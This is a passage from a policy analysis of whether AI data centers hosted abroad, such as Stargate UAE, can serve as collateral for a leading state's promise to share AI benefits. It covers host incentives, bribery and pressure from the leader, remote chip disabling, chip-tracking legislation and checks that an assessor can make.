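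Growth in the payments, by contrast, increases the collateral needed. If the payments rose by 3 percent a year, the leader would gain $500 billion by breaking the promise, and the collateral would need to be 16.7 gigawatts of data centers. If they rose by 5 percent or more a year forever, no finite amount of collateral would be enough at this discount rate. A promise of a fixed share of AI income could come close to this if that income grew quickly for many years.

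### Why sharing needs less collateral than restraint

There is no agreed estimate of what dominance would be worth to the leader. Suppose, for comparison, that it would be worth $1 trillion a year. By the same arithmetic, a promise not to seize it would need 667 gigawatts of collateral, more than thirty times the server capacity that Epoch AI tracked. Collateral could therefore secure a limited promise to share benefits even if no plausible amount could secure a promise not to seize dominance.

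Patell and Guest worry that today's large sums may come to seem trivial. This is a serious objection for a promise of restraint, because the value of dominance could grow while the stake stayed the same. But a fixed payment becomes trivial along with the collateral. If the leader grows ten times richer, $200 billion of collateral matters less to it, but so does the $10 billion a year it would save by defaulting, so the collateral still outweighs the saving.

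Other harms from defaulting may also do more to deter the leader when the payment is small relative to its wealth. Patell and Guest think reputational damage would probably be too weak to restrain a dominant state, though unlikely to be zero. A leader that would barely notice the payment might keep paying to avoid even modest damage.

The objection becomes strong again if the leader promises a share of income. Suppose it promises 1 percent of an AI income of $1 trillion, which then grows to $10 trillion. The annual payment rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, and at 5 percent the collateral needed rises from $200 billion to $2 trillion, even without allowing for further growth. If the collateral stays at $200 billion, it covers only a tenth of what is needed.

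It also applies if AI makes computing power abundant, because the leader could then replace the lost chips cheaply, while a payment fixed in money would cost as much as before. Patell and Guest suggest pledging assets that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts, or increasing the stake as the American economy grows. The second idea fits data centers better, but the leader would have to add to the stake before becoming dominant, because it might refuse afterwards.

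A promise to share technology needs more collateral than the technology's market price suggests. A leader might withhold its best models to keep other states weak, even if the models would cost little to supply. By defaulting, it would then gain some of the value of dominance, so collateral equal to the models' price would be far too small to deter it. Promises of money avoid most of this problem, although a large enough sum could also help a rival catch up.

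### Signs that the stake is too small

A quick test is to divide the leader's expected loss by the annual payment it would save by breaking its promise. If one gigawatt worth $30 billion backs a promise of $10 billion a year, and forfeiture is certain, the leader recovers its loss after about three years of not paying (slightly longer with discounting). If the chance of forfeiture is one half, recovery takes about a year and a half. A promise meant to last much longer than that needs more collateral.

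A calculation that works only with favourable assumptions is also a bad sign, for example if it counts chips that belong to the host, uses the highest estimate of lost output, or treats forfeiture as certain. Negotiators can repeat the calculation with replacement cost alone and a 50% chance of forfeiture. If the stake then falls well below the gain from default, the beneficiary is relying on the leader's goodwill for the difference.

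The leader's plans may show that losing its data centers abroad would do it little harm. The leader might use them only for local customers and keep its research at home. It might also build enough spare capacity at home to take over their work. That would be especially worrying if a large payment were due soon.

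## Choosing who holds the data centers

To punish a default, a host must be both able and willing to act. If there is a 90 percent chance that it can seize or shut down the data centers, and a one-in-three chance that it would do so if it could, the chance of forfeiture is 30 percent.

Most host states could seize the data centers on their territory, at least from an AI leader that is not yet dominant. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state may guard its own site abroad, as it does an embassy, but the host can still take the site by force. Candidate hosts therefore differ more in their willingness to seize the data centers than in their ability to do so.

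### What would make a host willing

Suppose the chips would be worth $15 billion to any host that seized them. The host would lose rent, trade and the leader's goodwill, which together are worth $5 billion to an independent host and $25 billion to an ally that relies on the leader for its defense. A host that is also a beneficiary expects $20 billion from the promise, and would lose that amount by seizing the chips while the leader was still paying.

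| Host | Result of seizing after a default | Result of seizing while the leader pays |
|---|---|---|
| Independent beneficiary | Gains $10 billion | Loses $10 billion |
| Rival with no share in the promise | Gains $10 billion | Gains $10 billion |
| Dependent ally with no share in the promise | Loses $10 billion | Loses $10 billion |

Collateral requires a holder that would seize the chips after a default and leave them alone otherwise. Only the beneficiary would do this. The rival would seize the chips even if the leader kept its promise, and the ally would not seize them even after a default. But if the beneficiary expected less than $10 billion from the promise, it too would gain by seizing the chips from a leader that kept it.

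If the beneficiary in this example could only shut the chips down, it would lose $5 billion by doing so and gain nothing directly. It would then shut them down only to make the leader resume payment or to show that it carries out its threats.

### Comparing the candidates

A beneficiary has the best reason to punish a default. Stafford and Trager (2022) found a related advantage in a model of technological competition. In the model, a lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The lagging country can resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the bargain can hold even if the leader could not credibly promise simply to pay. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the countries can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

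A beneficiary also has weaknesses as a host. Many of the countries that most need a share of AI income lack the spare electricity for a large data center and could not withstand much retaliation. A leader could also pay the host its share and cheat everyone else, so that the host would lose by acting against the leader. A single payment into a common fund would prevent this, because the leader could not pay only the host.

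The leader would most readily accept a host that is a dependent ally, because such an ally would be reluctant to seize the data centers if the leader broke its promise. That reluctance also makes the ally a poor holder of collateral. An ally with independent courts may be somewhat better than the table suggests, since a court might order a forfeiture that the government would rather avoid.

A rival would be willing to seize the data centers but could not be trusted to wait for a default. It might also value the chips more than other hosts would. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that China's production of AI chips in 2025 was only 1 to 4 percent of America's, so a large American data center on Chinese soil would be very valuable to China. The United States restricts even Chinese companies' remote use of such chips, and it seems very unlikely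 to agree to put them in China.

A neutral state is under less pressure from the leader than an ally is, but it may not care whether the leader keeps its promise. Its best reason to enforce the promise would be to protect its reputation as a custodian. If other states paid it to hold their assets, it could lose that business by ignoring a default or by seizing assets without one. If the business is worth enough, the neutral state therefore has reason to seize the assets after a default and not otherwise, as a beneficiary does.

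An international body would have no use for the chips, which would make it a more impartial judge of whether the leader had defaulted. But with no territory or police, it would have to rely on a state to carry out any forfeiture it ordered. If the body has a 60 percent chance of giving the order and the state has a 50 percent chance of obeying, the chance of forfeiture is only 30 percent. The leader might also have enough votes in the body to block the order.

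### The neutral data center

Harack and colleagues develop the idea of a neutral site in most detail, but mainly for a different purpose. They want states to be able to show that their AI computations follow agreed rules without revealing military or commercial secrets. They propose a data center controlled by a third state or an international institution. Both the state being checked and the state checking it would inspect and monitor the site. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the site.

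Such a data center could be quite small if it only checked other computations. But Harack and colleagues also consider moving much larger workloads there, including the training of new models. A state that did so would lose some of its compute if it left the agreement, so the data center would also make the state's commitments more credible. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move compute to neutral territory gradually and in step with each other. They think construction could start almost immediately, although some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

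This last use comes close to collateral, but Harack and colleagues have in mind states that accept common rules and all have something to lose, whereas in a sharing arrangement only the leader may have anything at stake. Joint control would stop the leader from removing its chips, but it could also delay a host that wanted to punish a default. A right to wipe the machines would protect secrets but would not by itself deprive the host of usable hardware. A right to destroy them would leave the host nothing to capture, though the leader would still lose its chips.

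They also see no reason to think that a neutral data center used for verification would give its host much diplomatic or military power. They regard this as an advantage, and suggest that using several sites in different countries would further reduce the risk of a host gaining such power. If the data center is collateral, however, its host needs at least enough power to impose serious losses on a party that breaks its promise.

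### How the leader could buy off or pressure the holder

The side deals that worried Schelling could defeat collateral. Suppose the leader would save $20 billion by defaulting and lose $30 billion by forfeiture, and a neutral host would gain only $2 billion by seizing the chips. The collateral seems large enough to deter default. But the leader could default and offer the host $3 billion to do nothing. The host would be $1 billion better off than by seizing the chips, the leader would still be $17 billion ahead, and the beneficiaries would get nothing. Doubling the collateral would not help if the host still accepted $3 billion. Collateral deters such a default only if the host would demand more than the leader saves by defaulting.

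A host that bargained hard would ask for more, because forfeiture would cost the leader $30 billion. If the two sides settled halfway between the host's $2 billion and that $30 billion, the price would be $16 billion, still less than the leader would save.

The beneficiaries could raise the price by promising the host a reward for acting. A reward of $20 billion would bring the host's gain from forfeiture to $22 billion, so the leader would have to pay more than it saved. If this deterred the leader, the beneficiaries would never have to pay the reward. But poor countries may not be able to make such a promise believable, though they could perhaps borrow the money or persuade a richer state to guarantee it.

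Bribing a beneficiary is less of a problem, because the bribe is in effect part of what the leader owed it. The leader may still get away with paying less than it promised.

The leader may find it easier to threaten the host than to bribe it. If the leader threatens to cut off trade, chips or military protection worth more to the host than the reward for acting, the host may give in without the leader having to carry out the threat. The leader can also pursue its claims under its own law, particularly if its companies operate the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, advises governments that work with foreign operators to assess how much political capital they could devote to a conflict over jurisdiction. A country hosting collateral would need to make that assessment before signing, because the conflict would come when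 the leader had the most reason to win it.

These pressures will probably grow as the leader becomes more powerful, so the chance of forfeiture when the agreement is signed is a poor guide to the chance when payments are due.

### Would the UAE act?

The UAE is well placed to act against a data center on its soil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that its officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. Presumably, officials could also order those utilities to cut a data center's power. An Emirati company is building Stargate UAE and probably owns the chips in it.

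The UAE's willingness to enforce the promises is much more doubtful. It depends on American military support in a region where Iran struck data centers in March 2026. Its AI industry depends on American chips, and G42 could lose its exemption from the licence requirement in April 2027. Washington could therefore put heavy pressure on the UAE without breaking any of the published terms.

The UAE has given in to this kind of pressure before. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, which draws on a research visit in late 2024, reports that G42 sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and removed Chinese equipment from its data centers to secure American chips. A G42 representative valued the discarded hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though much of it had already depreciated considerably. An Emirati strategist told the visitors that in AI the country had put "all our eggs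 in one basket" with the United States.

But the UAE kept some of its ties to China. CSIS cites a report that the Chinese investments went to another Abu Dhabi fund, Lunate, which the UAE's national security adviser also oversees. China remained the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. The UAE may therefore be able to resist some American demands, especially where its own money is involved.

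According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, if the Gulf states concluded that the United States was not keeping its side of the bargain, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or even try to seize the chips, while the United States could withhold export licences. The Gulf states have their own interests at stake in this bargain.

The UAE would have less reason to punish a default on a promise to poorer countries, because it would have lost nothing itself. Seizing the chips would risk its supply of new ones, its investments in America and its military protection. Designers of such an arrangement should assume that the UAE would almost certainly not act on behalf of others unless it had a large share in the same fund, and even then American pressure might stop it.

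### Dividing the compute among several hosts

Suppose the leader posts $60 billion of data centers in one host country, which has a 30 percent chance of acting after a default. If the leader defaults, its expected loss is $18 billion. Dividing the data centers equally among three hosts, each with an independent 30 percent chance of acting, leaves the expected loss unchanged. But the chance of at least some penalty rises from 30 percent to about 66 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the chance of losing everything falls from 30 percent to less than 3 percent.

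Dividing the data centers among several holders does no more to deter a leader that cares only about its expected loss. It helps against a leader that mainly fears being punished at all, but may weaken the deterrent against one that would willingly lose $20 billion and fears only losing the full $60 billion.

The hosts could deter more if they jointly controlled all the collateral. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that run only with a licence that several parties must issue jointly. If all the parties must agree, any one of them can stop the chips, whether or not there has been a default. The table assumes that each host has a 10 percent chance of acting wrongly while the leader pays. The last column is the difference between the first two columns, multiplied by $60 billion.

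| Who can cause forfeiture | Expected loss after default | Expected loss while paying | Largest gain from default that this deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each host, for its own third | 30% | 10% | $12 billion |
| Any one host, for everything | 66% | 27% | $23 billion |
| Any two hosts together, for everything | 22% | 3% | $11 billion |

Letting any one host shut down all the data centers does the most to deter a leader from breaking its promise. But a leader that kept its promise would still face a 27 percent chance of losing all its collateral, so it would probably not sign the agreement.

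These figures also hold only if the hosts decide independently, which is unlikely if they all depend on the leader. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the leader can frighten all three into doing nothing. If it can't, each has a 75 percent chance of acting. Each host still has an overall 30 percent chance of acting, but the chance that at least one does falls from 66 percent to 39. If any one host can stop everything, the arrangement now deters only breaches that would gain the leader up to about $7 billion. The two-host rule would deter breaches worth up to about $19 billion, because hosts that the leader fails to frighten are likely to act together.

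The hosts' shared dependencies include American chips. In 2025 Just Security called the United States "the only game in town" for large-scale AI hardware. If American chips remain that hard to replace, Washington could threaten three hosts almost as easily as one. Hosts on different continents, with different trading partners and their own defenses, would still be more independent than three neighbors in the Gulf. They could also agree in advance to act together, so that no host would face retaliation alone.

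### Seizure without default

A host may be tempted to take the chips even if the leader keeps its promise. Just Security raises the possibility that AI could become so strategically important that the Gulf states would want more control over the data centers. In the first table, a beneficiary loses $10 billion by seizing the chips from a leader that pays. If the chips were worth $40 billion to the beneficiary instead of $15 billion, seizing them would gain it $15 billion.

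A promise of a share in AI income requires more collateral, but it would partly offset the host's growing incentive to seize the chips as they became more valuable, because the host's share would probably grow too.

The host could also use the threat of seizure to demand more money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI data centers to the oil exporters in OPEC. They think hosts could probably do real harm with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power, if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. They don't estimate the harm, and losing 1 percent of its computing power would delay a fast-growing leader by only a few days. But a company whose own data center was at risk might pay a lot to keep it.

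Even without making a drastic threat, the host country can raise taxes or require a company to take on local partners once the company has built a data center there, as long as complying costs the company less than moving elsewhere. Dividing the data centers among several countries limits this leverage, because each country holds only part of the compute.

### The American debate over building abroad

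Critics of the Gulf deals regard this leverage as a reason to keep the most important data centers elsewhere. Shortly before the deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the United States could become as dependent on the region for AI as it once was for oil. They also feared that American technology would leak to China, and that cheap Gulf energy and capital would force every American AI company to build there to compete. They thought the United States could find enough power at home by reforming its permitting process, or in reliable allies such as Canada and Norway.

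Supporters replied that the deals would bring in capital and draw the Gulf states away from China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a group that includes both critics, argue that the United States cannot build all the necessary infrastructure at home. They say that power is short, local opposition to data centers is growing, and some foreign customers need fast connections or must by law keep their data in their own country. They therefore favor spreading data centers across allied democracies, with a limited role for the Gulf. Brookings likewise thinks the decision should depend on the host, the operator and the kind of work the data center does.

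Some of the critics' objections apply to collateral more than others. A leader could keep its most sensitive research at home and use the sites abroad to serve customers. This would put fewer secrets at risk, but a gigawatt of the same equipment would cost just as much to replace. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would themselves have accepted a deal that let American companies build some data centers in the Gulf while keeping their largest and most sophisticated operations elsewhere.

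The objection to dependence is harder to answer, because a host that can punish a default has some power over the leader. The allies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend would probably use that power less recklessly than a rival, but they might not use it even after a default. For a sharing promise, the best hosts are probably several beneficiaries that stand to receive large shares of the benefits and can withstand some American pressure. An ally that met both conditions could be one of them.

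### Signs of a host that will not act, or will act too readily

A host that has repeatedly given up its own projects under pressure from the leader is unlikely to risk more for somebody else. A host is also a riskier choice if its chip supply depends on approvals that the leader must keep renewing, or if its officials refuse to say publicly what they would do after a default. Beneficiaries should be especially wary if the host would still be paid after the leader stopped paying everyone else.

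Other signs suggest that a host might seize the data centers even if the leader has not defaulted. The host's own AI companies may be desperately short of chips, or it may face a budget crisis and have a buyer ready for the computing power. Its officials may bring up the data centers in disputes over trade or arms. Its share of the promised benefits may also be small compared with what the chips would be worth to it.

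## Finding out what the host can take and what the leader can disable

Even a determined host can act only through the parts of a data center that it controls. It can nearly always stop the machines, because they run on its electricity. Using them itself is harder, because that takes software, keys and engineers that the leader may control.

### Who controls each layer

Often a local company owns the building and an American company operates the machines inside it. Microsoft's data centers in the UAE are an example. According to CSIS, G42 and its data center developer, Khazna, were building three for Microsoft in late 2024, with capacities of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. The table shows who typically controls what at such a site. Firmware is the low-level software built into the hardware.

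| Layer | Usual controller | What the host could do | What the leader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Local owner, under the host's law | Occupy the site and lock out the operator | Bring legal claims |
| Power and cooling | Local owner and utilities | Cut the supply | Very little |
| Network | Local telecoms companies outside the site, the operator inside it | Cut off foreign users | Disconnect the site from its own systems abroad |
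| Chips | The operator, though within the host's reach | Take possession | Withhold spare parts and repairs |
| Firmware and keys | Chipmaker and operator | Very little | Stop updates and withdraw keys |
| Model weights | The AI company | Take the stored copy, which may be unreadable | Withdraw the keys and use another copy |
| Skilled staff | The operator | Hire those willing to stay | Recall the rest |

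The local owner's part, the building, is the cheaper one. Khazna's chief executive put the average construction cost of a group of its new data centers at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE works out to about $38 million per megawatt, including chips. If the two figures are comparable, the building accounts for between a fifth and a third of the total.

Contracts and export rules extend American control further. CSIS cites reports that, under its deal with Microsoft, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. When the two countries announced the Abu Dhabi campus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Washington would authorize such data centers only if they worked with operators and cloud companies it had approved. The National's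 *Trump AI diplomacy* quotes his examples of such companies, which are all American.

Outsiders can rarely tell exactly who controls a data center. In *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, Yu (2026) argues that financing and operating agreements, which companies rarely publish, determine who controls access, prices and data. He cites a paper that mapped 46 announced African AI projects worth $12.7 billion and found that physical investment was growing while a few global technology companies kept control of the computing.

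### How often American companies are in charge

The best available count comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which covered 193 countries and found 775 data center projects outside the United States, in 123 countries. The researchers asked an AI search tool the same question about each country and checked the results by hand. Where the tool found nothing clear, they used ordinary searches and industry databases. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. They used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity because few projects disclose how many chips they have.

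American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the investment value, so American companies tended to run the larger sites. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share of the value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its data centers.

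The 48 percent figure is uncertain, mainly because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. The American share would be 48 percent if American companies ran none of that and 84 percent if they ran all of it. The sample also includes planned projects, some of which may never be built, and it ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals. Epoch AI's figures imply that the Abu Dhabi campus alone would cost $190 billion, more than half the $360 billion value of the whole sample.

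The study combines its result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. American law could then reach about 76 percent of the total, made up of the 54 percent at home and 48 percent of the rest. But the researchers stress that a legal claim is weaker than control, because several governments may claim authority over the same data center. The host might order an operator to keep the machines running while Washington orders it to withdraw. Most American operators have more to lose at home, so they would probably obey Washington's orders when they could do so remotely.

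A host that replaced the operator would still depend on American suppliers. In every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify, an American company had designed them.

### Digital embassies

A leader that feared seizure might ask the host to treat its site as a digital embassy, a facility where a foreign country's data and computing stay under that country's own law. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep essential government data there, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

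The treaty makes Estonia's premises inviolable, much like those of an ordinary embassy. If a leader's data center had the same status, the host's officials could not lawfully enter it without consent. Forfeiture would breach such a treaty unless it made an exception for default. The host could still break in or cut the power, but that would break its word and give the leader a defensible reason to retaliate.

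Bahrain passed a domestic law that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud facilities. A host can usually repeal such a law more easily than it can leave a treaty. A Saudi draft law would also let foreign law apply, at three types of site. A private hub would operate entirely under the foreign country's law. In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run their work under that law. In a virtual hub, foreign work in a shared facility could run under it too.

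For a data center to work as collateral, foreign law should cover as little of the site as the leader will accept. If it covers only data and model weights, the leader's secrets are legally protected and the host keeps its normal powers over the building, the electricity and the chips. The host would give up the powers it needs after a default if foreign law covered the whole site. A guarantee of supply could have the same effect. The World Economic Forum suggests protections to stop surges in the host's own demand from squeezing out foreign users, and a broadly worded version could make any power cut unlawful.

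### Disabling chips from a distance

An operator's fastest option is to withdraw the credentials and encryption keys that its staff use to run the machines, which makes the data and models stored at the site unreadable. This leaves the chips undamaged, so it protects secrets more than it reduces the hardware's value.

Ending support works more slowly. Large clusters need software updates, replacement parts and engineers who know how the whole system fits together, and without them a seized data center would probably deteriorate over months. American lawmakers have also considered restricting support for the machines that make chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an early version of a bill called the Match Act would have barred companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines already in use. The later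 version requires them to get American permission instead.

Location checks show where a chip is. Governments want to use them to catch smugglers, but the checks would reveal little after a forfeiture, because a host that seized a data center would presumably leave the chips in place.

A hardware lock would have the largest effect. A chip with such a lock would stop or slow down unless it kept receiving authorization. If only the leader could authorize the chips, it could make them useless to a host that seized them. But a lock could also help enforce the promise if a third party controlled it, or if several parties issued the authorization jointly, as in the scheme that Harack and colleagues discuss. The chips could then be stopped after a default without anyone entering the building.

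### What chips now on sale can do

Nvidia says its chips contain no such lock. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. It compares such a switch to the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, the company repeated that no feature allows Nvidia "or a remote actor" to disable its chips.

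CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of putting a backdoor in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies it, but has a commercial reason to do so, since foreign customers might avoid chips that Washington could switch off. A host that depends on the chips would want its own engineers to check.

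Chips now on sale can, however, report on themselves. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) described a way to check which country a chip is in, which customers could add through an optional software update. In May 2026 Nvidia released its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, for general use. Customers install a program that collects data on temperature, power use and errors. Nvidia says the program is read-only and cannot change how the machines are set up. The service also checks that each chip is genuine and that its firmware has not been tampered with, but only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supports the monitoring but not this check.

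On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 chips, compared with the roughly 350,000 that a gigawatt site would need. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

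Such a service could help a beneficiary confirm that the promised chips exist and are in the right country. But the data goes to an American company, so the beneficiary would be checking the leader's collateral with the help of a firm on the leader's side.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill introduced in May 2025, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

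In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. The draft lets companies comply through inspections, written statements or signals from the chips, so even a strict reading of it would not necessarily require new hardware.

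On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to join the annual defense package, which Congress still had to pass. The Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

None of the measures described so far would require companies to build in a kill switch. But Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a 2025 press report that the bill as introduced left room for further security measures, including remote kill switches. A host that signs an agreement now should therefore expect chips that Washington can track, and allow for the possibility that a later generation can be disabled remotely.

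### How remote disabling changes the host's incentives

Suppose a cluster is worth $30 billion to the leader. A host that seized it in working order would gain $20 billion. If the cluster stopped working, the host would lose $5 billion in rent and other income. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, excluding the payment the leader owes.

| What happens after a default | Leader | Host |
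|---|---|---|
| The host does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The host seizes the cluster in working order | −30 | +20 |
| The host seizes the cluster and the leader disables it | −30 | −5 |
| The host shuts the cluster down | −30 | −5 |

Disabling the chips turns the host's gain of 20 into a loss of 5, but it does not reduce the leader's loss, because the leader has already lost the use of the chips. Remote disabling therefore weakens the host's motive to act without changing the harm it can do. In the earlier condition for deterrence, the chance of forfeiture, q, falls while m stays at 30.

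How far the host's expected gain from seizure falls depends partly on how likely the host thinks the disabling is to work. If the chance is 50 percent, the host still gains $7.5 billion on average. The expected gain reaches zero only when the chance is 80 percent. A reliable hardware lock might raise the chance that high, but withdrawing only the leader's keys and engineers might not.

Remote disabling also protects a leader that keeps its promise, because a host gains nothing by stealing chips it cannot use. Suppose a leader has posted $30 billion in collateral and, without remote disabling, expects a 60 percent chance of forfeiting it after a default and a 20 percent chance if it keeps its promise. Defaulting raises its expected loss by $12 billion, so the collateral deters any default that would gain it less than that. Now suppose remote disabling lowers the two chances to 40 percent and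 2 percent. The collateral still deters defaults worth up to $11.4 billion, but the expected loss for a leader that keeps its promise falls from $6 billion to $0.6 billion. A leader might agree to post much more collateral on those terms.

The result depends on the host still having a reason to act. One way to give it one is to pay it for an authorized shutdown, using money the leader can't reach. A payment of $8 billion would leave the host $3 billion better off. This restores the compensation Williamson thought a holder should get, without giving the host a reason to want the chips.

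A host that is owed money has another motive for switching the cluster off, because it can demand payment before switching it back on. If the leader owes the host $12 billion and the outage costs the host $5 billion, the shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of getting paid is above about 42 percent. The two sides can also bargain after a seizure in which the leader has disabled the chips. The disabled chips are worth nothing to the host, but they would be worth $30 billion to the leader if it got them back and could restart them, so it could settle its debt in exchange for them. Permanently disabling the chips makes a settlement less likely because the leader would have nothing left to recover.

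### When the host's own services run on the same chips

The host's position is much weaker if its hospitals, ministries or banks depend on the cluster. If losing those services would cost the host a further $25 billion, a shutdown would cost it $30 billion in total, as much as it would cost the leader. The host would be unlikely to shut the cluster down to recover a $20 billion payment unless it expected the outage to be very short.

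The leader could also threaten to withdraw the services if the host even prepares a forfeiture. If withdrawing them would cost the leader only $3 billion in lost business, it could carry out the threat cheaply. The host would then stand to lose more from the withdrawal than the leader would lose from the forfeiture.

This could happen in the UAE, where much of Stargate UAE may serve local customers. Nobody appears to have published a plan for running their services without American companies.

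Putting the host's services in a separate building, with its own power supply, would let the host shut down the leader's machines without harming itself. That would not be enough if the services still used the leader's models, since the leader could withdraw access to them wherever they ran. The host would also need models it could run itself, on its own chips and with its own engineers.

Microsoft officials told the CSIS visitors that high switching costs could "lock" the UAE into American technology. The visitors were skeptical, pointing out that large AI companies have enough engineers to work across several platforms and that the American developer Anthropic already used more than one cloud provider. G42 has tried to make its services work on several kinds of chip, including those made by Cerebras and Qualcomm. But both of those companies are American and subject to the same export controls,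 so this strategy reduces G42's dependence on Nvidia more than its dependence on the US government.

### Which work makes the best collateral

Beyond the cost of replacing the hardware, the leader's losses depend on whether the cluster trains new models, runs research experiments or serves customers.

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. If the host stops it, the leader can resume from the last saved copy, so it loses little work, but it needs another cluster of similar size. Suppose the new model would earn $24 billion a year and the interruption delays it by two months. The leader loses up to $4 billion, or almost nothing if it has a spare cluster at home. Training also puts unreleased model weights on the host's territory, which makes a successful theft more valuable and gives the leader a good reason to refuse to train there.

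Research makes poor collateral. It usually consists of many smaller experiments, which the leader can divide among its remaining sites if it loses one. The loss could be serious if computing power is scarce, but outsiders would find it very hard to measure. Experiments can also reveal methods the leader wants to keep secret.

Both sides can use contracts and prices to estimate the income from work for customers. If the host shuts the site down, the customers notice at once. The leader can redirect their requests to other data centers if it has spare capacity, though service will be slower, and it may not be able to move customers whose data must stay in a particular country. If a cluster earned $10 billion a year and the leader could redirect 80 percent of the work, losing the cluster would cost the leader only $2 billion a year in income. The leader could also move this work, like any other,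 off the site before a planned default.

Customer-facing work is probably the best choice despite this, because its value is the easiest to check and it doesn't have to expose unreleased models. It works best when most customers are businesses outside the host country, so that a shutdown hurts the leader without cutting off the host's hospitals and ministries. The Gulf sites could suit this, since Microsoft planned its three Emirati data centers for running models rather than training them. The National describes the Abu Dhabi campus as a base for serving nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

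An operator can change what a cluster does without telling anyone outside. Yu argues that a government cannot enforce commitments about a data center without auditing what runs inside it. If nobody can check the workload, negotiators should value the data center as collateral only at the cost of replacing its hardware.

### Checks an assessor can make

1. Read the operating, supply and financing contracts. They should show who owns the chips, who holds the administrator accounts and encryption keys, and which country's law applies to the equipment as well as to the data.
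2. Ask the host to switch off one of the leader's halls for an hour at an agreed time. This would test whether it can do so without interrupting its own services, and whether officials, the utility and the building's owner know whose order to follow.
3. Have independent engineers estimate how long the site could run without foreign staff, updates or spare parts. If the answer is a few weeks, the value of seizing it is close to zero, whatever the chips cost.
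4. List the chips by model and find out whether any function needs regular authorization from abroad. Repeat the check after major software updates and whenever the leader installs a new generation.
5. List the host's public services that would fail if the site went dark or the leader withdrew its models, and ask how long the backups would last.
6. Fill in the payoff table with local figures, once for chips that still work after seizure and once for chips that don't. If the host comes out ahead only when the chips work, the agreement should pay it for a shutdown.

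## Estimating how long the collateral keeps its value

Collateral may outweigh the leader's gain from default when the agreement is signed but be far too small a few years later. The leader keeps building compute elsewhere, so the hosted site matters less to it. The hosted chips age, and a replacement site may become quicker to build. These changes are gradual, and public data give some idea of their pace. But the leader can also move its work off the site whenever it chooses before defaulting, and outsiders might not notice.

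### Growth of compute elsewhere

Suppose the hosted site stays the same size while the leader's total compute grows g-fold a year. After t years, the hosted share is its starting value divided by g^t. It has halved when g^t equals 2, so its half-life in years is:

ln 2 / ln g

The half-life is one year if total compute doubles annually (g = 2), and 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months, if it triples.

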